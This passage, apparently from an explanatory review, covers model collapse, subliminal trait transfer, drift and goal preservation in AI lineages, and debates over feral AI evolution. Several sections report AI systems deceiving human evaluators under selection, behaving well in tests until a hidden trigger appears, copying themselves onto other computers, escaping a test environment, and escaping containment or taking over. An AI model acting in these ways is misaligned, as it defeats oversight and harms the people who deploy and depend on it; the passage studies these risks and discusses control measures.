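Collapse can therefore be slow if samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves for a similar model that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 10,000 times should last about a thousand times as long as one that occurred 10 times.

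*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides small samples, which arise when a model cannot represent the data exactly and when training fails to find the best version of the model. These errors can speed up collapse or slow it down. An image generator in Gilestro's experiments was biased towards its most common outputs and went from thirty kinds of image to one within 15 generations. Networks that generated sequences of symbols instead gave some probability to items absent from their training data, and lost diversity more slowly than drift alone would predict.

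### Whether real data prevents collapse

Many of the early experiments discarded the old data and trained each model only on the latest model's outputs. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories, then used each model's stories to train the next. Error rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier stories, including the original set.

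The larger amount of data did not explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a training set that grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved the result for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first. If data accumulate, the newest outputs make up only 1/i of generation i's training set and add 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. For the growing set of purely synthetic data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 generations and has no upper limit.

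Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image generator. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

Gilestro calculated how much real data a lineage needs if its parents' outputs are otherwise discarded. If m real samples join a much larger number of generated ones in each generation, diversity settles at 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 percent, regardless of how many generated samples there are. Immigration has the same effect in population genetics, where the number of migrants matters more than their share of the population.

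However, rare knowledge can disappear even when average diversity looks healthy. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has a 63 percent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. Real data also protect only the topics they cover. When Gilestro used a fixed number of real samples on one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 percent when the same number covered all ten topics evenly.

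Two other results seem to conflict but are compatible, because a lineage can stop deteriorating and still remain worse than models trained only on real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that even 1 percent real data changes whether models keep getting worse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, so more data may not make it as good as a model trained only on real data.

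Future training sets will probably gain both human-made and synthetic data. Theorists have studied this case comparatively little, according to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026).

### A language model that teaches its child

Hintze measured how much of a real language model survives when it can pass on knowledge only through its outputs. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, which Hintze had trained to write out a program for making a child model. The program collects text from the parent, builds a network of the same design with random weights, and trains it to match the probabilities that the parent gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The child also learns to write out the program, so it can reproduce too.

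After training on about 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of standard tests. For example, on a test where guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 55, the child would score about 35.

Reproduction passed on the program itself almost perfectly but most of the knowledge poorly. From about 1 billion tokens, most of the copies that the children wrote worked, and many were exact. One child's copy trained a grandchild, although Hintze measured knowledge only in the first generation.

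Parent and child agreed most on text that resembled the parent's own outputs, and the child kept more of the facts that the parent predicted with the most confidence. Model collapse likewise removes rare material first.

Some of the loss was probably due to the short training, which took two or three days on a single graphics processor. The parent had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many as the child. More training might narrow the gap considerably, but Hintze's forecasts differ. One fitted curve levels off at 41 percent of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well. Hintze also estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge.

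### Whether model collapse is a ratchet

Gilestro compares the permanent losses in model collapse to clicks of Muller's ratchet. In both processes, losses are hard to reverse. In the simple model, an item lost from every lineage cannot return, and a population whose collapsed output becomes its new standard never recovers what it lost.

But Muller's ratchet, as *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* defines it, also requires new harmful mutations and selection against them. Gilestro's simple model has neither, and Gilestro notes that it leaves out the mutations. In the model, a lineage that starts with 1,000 items can lose at most 999 of them.

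Model collapse in this simple form is therefore genetic drift rather than a ratchet. Trained networks are even less like a ratchet if they give some probability to items they have never seen, because a lost item may then come back.

Hintze's child model acquired new faults of its own, but one generation without competing lineages cannot show a ratchet. A strict ratchet would need a finite population of models that train their successors and add harmful faults in every generation. Selection would have to be weak enough for the best models to disappear by chance, and nobody could merge models or go back to a saved one. Developers who keep old weight files can stop such a ratchet at any time.

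### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on traits that its outputs do not visibly contain, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, then trained a "student" on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same base model but never saw the instruction about the animal. It tended to name that animal as its favourite more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

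The effect was stronger for politicians. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary student named Donald Trump in 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in 78 percent. But the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, reversed for some animals, and was almost absent in another model, Ministral-8B. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, since a simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

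Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest when LoRA added an intermediate number of trainable weights, and that it vanished when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent without any, compared with 9 percent before training.

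In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect after training all the weights of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not necessary for it. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and training data order.

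*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen. This may not contradict Tang and colleagues, because they tried many training settings and used a test that could detect small effects in a minority of students.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the effect comes from how often the teacher produces each number. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no pattern in their order. These random numbers still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in larger OLMo models. A teacher's preference can therefore slightly change how often it produces certain numbers, and a student that learns those frequencies may acquire the preference too.

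No copying error occurs in any of these experiments. Even if the training data matched their hash exactly, the student would still inherit a trait that its developers neither wanted nor noticed. Training aimed at one trait can also pass on another.

### Successors designed by AI

An AI system that designs its successor may pass on none of its own weights, only the code, data and training methods it chooses to include. Existing systems do something similar on a smaller scale. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Lo and Zhao describe, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

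Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of adaptation: selection among fixed behaviours, learning that offspring inherit, and a search in which agents also generate and test several variants of themselves. If learning is effective enough, the search is fastest and selection among fixed behaviours slowest, because agents that can learn do not have to wait for a rare type to spread. But if the test measures something other than what people intended, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

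Harris models a lineage of self-designing AIs as a tree. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to its descendants. Harris assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier design, because there are so many possible programs. The population therefore has no fixed equilibrium like Eigen's quasispecies.

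Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness may fall towards zero because selection has no alternatives to act on. If every program instead has at least some minimum probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself, the population's average growth factor per generation is at least η times the highest fitness the lineage can reach in the long run. Mean fitness may still go up and down forever.

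Harris gets a much stronger result from a condition called *η-locking*, which requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces exact copies. If the fitness that the lineage can reach has an upper limit, mean fitness then converges to the highest reachable value.

Suppose this value is 2 and η is 0.1. An unlocked program with fitness 2 leaves two offspring on average, but at least 0.2 of them are locked, so at most 1.8 are unlocked. Locked programs lose no offspring to redesign, so a locked program with fitness 1.95 multiplies by 1.95 in every generation.

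Locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 form one group, and all other programs form a second. The second group can grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation, because its locked members have a fitness of 1.9 or less and its fitter unlocked members keep losing offspring to the first group. Relative to the second group, the first grows by a factor of at least 1.95/1.9 per generation, or about 2.6 percent, which compounds to a factor of a thousand after about 266 generations. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 2, so mean fitness approaches 2.

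Locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population. Unlocked programs can go on producing new designs, but their share shrinks towards zero.

In Harris's model, improvements come from design rather than from copying errors, as they do in Eigen's. Exact copying therefore does not prevent further adaptation, and it preserves a good design when its redesigned successors turn out worse.

The result depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, a new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all the locked copies of earlier programs. Suppose 10 percent of those offspring are locked copies, 10 percent have an even fitter design and 80 percent do not work. If each new design is fit enough for its offspring to outnumber everything before them, about 80 percent of the population may not work in every generation, even while mean fitness grows without limit.

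A stored weight file counts as a locked copy only if people keep running it and give it computing power in proportion to its fitness. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, as well as systems that change how they design successors after observing other AIs or people.

High fitness in the model does not mean that a program is good for people. Harris shows that if a program can win computing power both by being capable and by deceiving its human evaluators, selection will favour both traits. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would reduce the reward for deception.

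## What error-free copying implies for drift in AI lineages

A lineage of AI models can drift in three ways. In *genetic drift*, chance changes how common each version is. In *neutral divergence*, separate lines of copies gradually grow apart as they pick up different harmless errors. In *goal drift*, an AI system comes to pursue a different goal. Exact copying stops neutral divergence but not genetic drift. It can keep a stored goal intact, but the goals of a system that learns may still change.

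### Genetic drift among exact copies

Genetic drift does not require copying errors, because it comes from chance differences in which replicators leave copies. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, each new program in a full population replaces one picked at random. According to *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, this random replacement causes genetic drift.

Suppose N exact copiers leave N offspring, and each offspring has a randomly chosen parent. Two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/N, and are then identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as their parents were. If H is the chance that two randomly chosen members differ, then in the next generation

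H′ = (1 − 1/N) × H

In a population of 1,000 exact copiers, drift removes half the diversity in about 693 generations. The formula that gives this figure also describes the loss of diversity in model collapse, where N is the number of training samples instead of the number of copiers.

Copying errors would replace some of the lost diversity. If every error creates a new type, diversity settles at about 2NU/(1 + 2NU), where U is again the expected number of errors per copy. With 1,000 copiers and one error per thousand copies, diversity is two-thirds. With exact copying it falls to zero, so a single type eventually takes over. If all types are equally fit, each type's chance of being the last one left equals its initial share.

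People decide which models to run, and their decisions can easily outweigh drift. If each generation they make 10 percent more copies of one version than of the others, its share grows from 10 to 90 percent in about 46 generations. A company can also retire a model on all its servers in a day. However, a saved file can bring back a version that no longer runs anywhere, whereas a gene that disappears from every organism is normally lost permanently.

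Concentrated decisions can also make chance more important. If a million copies belong to ten companies, and each company runs only one model, the copies behave more like a population of ten than one of a million. If each company adopted the model of a randomly chosen company in every round, diversity would fall by a tenth per round and halve in less than seven.

### Neutral divergence

The geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that harmless mutations accumulate at a rate that does not depend on population size. If U is the average number of harmless errors per copy, a population of N copiers produces NU of them per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to every member. The expected number that spread is NU × 1/N = U per generation.

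Two separate lines therefore diverge by about 2U errors per generation. The unchecked 2-terabyte weight file from the earlier example averages 0.16 errors per copy. If all of them were harmless, two lines of copies would differ in about 32 places after 100 generations. The unused story in one of Hintze's lineages changed partly in this way, because selection did not act on its meaning.

With exact copying, U is zero and the lines never diverge. Biologists use neutral differences as a clock to estimate when two species separated, but verified copies have no such differences. The thousandth copy is identical to the first, so nobody can tell from the file how many times it has been copied. If two related weight files differ, something other than verified copying, such as fine-tuning, must have changed at least one of them.

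### Preserving data and preserving goals

An AI system's goals can change even if all its files are intact. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it does not prevent unwanted changes that result from "correct processing of data".

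A system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. Whether this changes its goals depends on how it stores them. If it keeps them in a separate file that learning never alters, error correction can preserve that file, possibly for a billion years. But human values seem to be spread across many habits of thought, intuitions and rules of thumb, and new experiences sometimes shift them. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI might work the same way.

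Even keeping a goal in a separate file might not prevent drift, because the goal's meaning depends on concepts that the system learns. For example, the system's idea of democracy could change while the file containing an instruction to preserve democracy kept the same wording and the same hash.

A hash is also a poor test of learning. If a system learns by adjusting its weights, every adjustment changes the hash, so a strict check would block a useful new skill as well as a harmful new goal. If the system instead learns by keeping notes that it reads before each task, its behaviour can change while the weight file still passes the check.

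AI goals may nevertheless be more stable than human ones. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new information, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such changes were probably useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes a system's goals could avoid building in the same causes of change, although the system would still need to learn.

### Resets, supervision and votes

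Finnveden and colleagues also ask whether an institution run by AI could keep its goals fixed even if some of its systems drifted. The simplest method is to reset a system to an earlier version that has passed thorough tests. Suppose a system that keeps learning has a 0.1 percent chance per day of its goals shifting. After 1,000 days without a reset, the chance that they have shifted is about 63 percent. If the system is reset every night, the chance on any given day stays at 0.1 percent, so a system with altered goals would still be doing the work on about one day in every thousand.

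A reset erases what the system has learned, so it does not suit long projects. For these, Finnveden and colleagues propose supervision by copies that have learned less. An AI working as an engineer might spend a long time on a design, while copies that had spent much less time on the subject approved each new idea. The copies would only have to stop catastrophic decisions, not recognize the best ones.

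A supervisor that knows less may also reject a sound decision because it doesn't understand it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an incomplete summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggest strict rules about what counts as a faithful summary, or a very high standard of proof before a supervisor concludes that another system's goals have changed.

Another safeguard is to put the same question to several systems and follow the majority. If each of five systems has an independent 1 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. But identical copies that receive the same information tend to make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend giving the copies different summaries, with the evidence and arguments in different orders.

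An institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies, but a system may recognize situations that its testers cannot create. For instance, factoring a very large number can be practically impossible, but checking the factors takes only a multiplication. A system could behave well in every test and change its behaviour only when someone showed it the factors of a particular number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives such an input, or using tools that reveal its intentions from its internal computations.

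They think it more likely than not that an institution with all these methods could practically eliminate internal drift. This is a judgment about what is possible, not a prediction, and it assumes that people can first build AGI with the intended goals and that the institution has the time and money for slow, expensive checks. They also acknowledge that frequent resets and some tests could be seriously wrong if the AI systems have moral status.

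### Errors that every checker shares

One reader of the paper objected that a civilization could depart from its goal without noticing. In the reader's example, a civilization wants to create as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds a design that seems to produce twice as much from the same resources. The design actually produces something else, and the argument for it depends on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among the civilization's AIs.

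No file is corrupt in this example, and the stated goal has not changed. A reset would restore a system with the same flaw, and a vote would fail if most of the voters shared it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggested that an extremely cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values. The reader doubted that anyone could design a filter to recognize such reasoning. Stopping philosophy while technology advanced might not work either, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely.

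In reply, they broadly accepted the objection. A civilization that wants to keep thinking about its values cannot be sure of reaching the right conclusions, although it can repeat the process under different conditions and have many people and AIs review the arguments. They thought it would be a bad idea to instead give most AIs narrow jobs and let none of them work on ethics.

The reader also questioned whether feasibility was the right standard. If the only way to keep a goal fixed destroyed 99 percent of the future's potential value, the method would be feasible but hardly worth using.

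### Permanent strengths and permanent faults

Exact copying preserves good and bad traits equally well. If a developer tests one copy of a model, the results apply to every other copy that runs in the same way, however many copying steps lie between them. Finnveden and colleagues note that stability on a larger scale could likewise protect liberal democracy in the long run or make badly chosen values permanent.

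Testing can easily miss faults. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Suppose a model fails badly on one request in a million. A test of 100,000 typical requests has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. If developers then run a million copies and each handles 100 requests a day, there will be about 100 such failures every day.

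Identical copies also tend to fail at the same time. Suppose a request makes 1 percent of all models fail, and someone sends it to 1,000 models. If the models are all different, about ten fail. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails and a 1 percent chance that they all do (ignoring randomness in the models' answers). The average number of failures is the same, but losing all 1,000 at once may be much harder to recover from.

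Undirected selection cannot repair a fault that every copy shares, because it needs some copies without the fault. Lo and Zhao provide a way to calculate how quickly selection could act if such copies existed. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only one of the two succeeds in each generation. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. A lineage in which a fraction f choose it loses, on average,

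p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

of logarithmic growth per generation.

Suppose p is 0.7, but a faulty evaluation has trained every agent towards 0.5. The loss is then about 0.082 per generation, so a faulty lineage would typically shrink to a tenth of its original size relative to a lineage with the right behaviour in about 28 generations. Lo and Zhao find that selection on actual results can eventually correct a population that learned from the wrong evaluation, although this may be slow. But selection cannot do this if every agent is an exact copy with f = 0.5 and nothing else changes them, because no better lineage exists to replace them.

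A developer can still repair the fault by retraining one copy, testing it, computing a new hash and replacing all the other copies. Exact copying then spreads the repair as reliably as it spread the fault. Such a repair requires someone to notice the fault and to control the copies. Once a developer has published a weight file for anyone to download, faulty copies may remain in use indefinitely.

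### Domesticated or feral AI

Researchers disagree about whether selection among AI systems will make them dangerous. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that it will. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Hendrycks thinks competition among AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three principles, none of which requires copying errors, since companies can supply the variation by building different models.

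Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems evolve in this broad sense but deny that they will therefore become selfish. Dogs evolved too, but people decided which dogs would breed. AI companies, regulators and customers likewise favour obedient and helpful systems. Boudry and Friederich expect serious danger only if AI goes "feral", that is, reproduces and competes without human supervision.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. Selection in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In the digital environment Tierra, one of the paper's examples, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing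 time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

They think AI is moving towards an ecosystem, partly because anyone can copy and modify published models. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still selection by people. Thousands of breeders produced the different dog breeds without a common plan, and their differing tastes made it less likely that all dogs would develop the same trait. Someone who selects AI for fraud or addictiveness may do great harm, but the harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution.

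Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Müller's group regards it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that the agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. On the available description, Boudry seems right that people control selection. But they do not control variation in the same way, because the agents write the new code themselves.

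Müller and colleagues argue that breeders selected farm animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because skill at chess gives a program no influence over its operators. A system that can write software and persuade people has more ways to escape control, although this does not show that it would try.

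### Deception and self-copying

Researchers also disagree about whether current AI systems deceive people in the relevant sense. Müller and colleagues warn that deception could help AI to evolve. Boudry disputes this in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that biological deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry says that AI companies in fact retrain models that appear deceptive, so selection works against the trait.

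This pressure acts only on deception that companies detect. Undetected deception could still spread, as it does in Harris's model, even if the program had no drive to survive and nobody intended it.

Boudry also argues that people confuse an animal's goals, which are lasting drives such as self-preservation, with an AI system's goals, which are narrow targets for its current task. One commenter objected that some AI agents now pursue their targets for much longer. Another mentioned an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If this account is accurate, the agents did harm while pursuing a target, without any history of natural selection.

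Müller and colleagues base their warning partly on experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour but think it could allow an ecosystem to start. But if every copy were exact and nothing altered it afterwards, the systems could multiply and cause damage but could not adapt by natural selection beyond the types already present.

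Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the system around it. For copying, such an assessment would have to measure how often errors occur when the weight file is copied, and also establish whether agents can rewrite their code, retrain their copies or pass on notes.

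### Whether containment would select for escape

Any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction would favour the systems best able to evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives this warning in its summary of the argument, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate for this reason.

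The strength of the warning depends on the supply of variation. Suppose a billion escaped programs each make four copies per generation, and a security program destroys 99 percent of the copies. Each program then leaves an average of 0.04 surviving copies, and the population will probably be extinct after seven generations.

Suppose that, in a population of a billion, one program in a million evades the security program half the time. Those 1,000 programs leave two surviving copies each, so their number doubles every generation. After 20 generations there are about a billion programs again, all of them resistant.

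Verified copying would prevent resistant types from arising through copying errors. Containment that is 99 percent effective could therefore succeed against a uniform population of exact copiers, even though it would fail against bacteria. But a resistant type might be present from the start, a criminal might write one, or the programs might redesign themselves. The institute stresses that AI could pass on what it learns and improve by design, without relying on random mutations.

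The two sides expect different outcomes if containment fails. Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or dominate humans. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI would help hunt down feral AI. Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. However, AI that could maintain its own hardware would not depend on people the way a parasite depends on its host.

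A commenter on Boudry's article adds that feral dogs keep many traits from their domesticated ancestors and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AI might similarly stay docile. Exact copying would make this more likely because it would preserve whatever docility the first escaped copy had.

### Variation that error correction cannot reach

A more sweeping argument concerns AI that could rebuild its own hardware without people. Supporters of this argument accept that a computer can fix a flipped bit by comparing it with a reference copy, but they deny that error correction can contain the variation that arises when such an AI interacts with the world.

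An AI system would have to replace worn-out parts, and the new parts would differ slightly from the old ones in ways that no file records. It would also keep learning from events that nobody could predict. Variants that helped their own hardware last or multiply would become more common. This would happen even within a single AI, because its many parts would form a population.

To prevent harmful changes, a controller would have to detect each one, compare it with what people intended and correct it. It can check a flipped bit against a reference copy, but it has no such reference for the effects of a system's actions. Even in text, the word "kill" may be a threat or part of a film title. In a network of mines, factories and data centres, the possible interactions would multiply faster than a controller could model them. Since machines can survive conditions that people cannot, supporters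 of the argument expect selection to eventually produce an environment that kills everyone.

One reply accepts that error-correcting codes do not cover every change that comes from learning. But the codes can keep a program unchanged for a very long time, so that it can continue evaluating later changes by the original standards. Other safeguards may then hold learning within safe limits. For example, if a tool for inspecting AI systems revealed a plot to overthrow humanity, people could stop using those systems.

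The argument gives good reason to think that some variation would escape error correction, but it does not show that dangerous adaptations would evolve. Its supporters say evolution could fail to occur only if none of quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage. But an advantage must also be heritable over many generations and large enough to overcome chance, and checking new parts against the blueprint could keep many physical variants from being inherited. The supporters also do not calculate how fast selection would work. Their estimate that humans would be extinct within a few hundred years rests partly on extrapolating the growth in technology's energy use.

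Self-copying space probes are a simpler test of the disagreement. In one proposal, probes spread as fast as possible and start improving welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can. The instruction to make this switch might take up a billionth of a probe's memory, and error correction could preserve it throughout the journey.

Critics reply that a probe must learn to settle unfamiliar places, and that learning could make the instruction ineffective even if every bit of it survived. A rival group might also launch probes that spread faster because they were free to change themselves. Storing the instruction would hardly slow a probe down, so the rival's probes would have an advantage mainly if the safeguards against goal drift also blocked useful learning.
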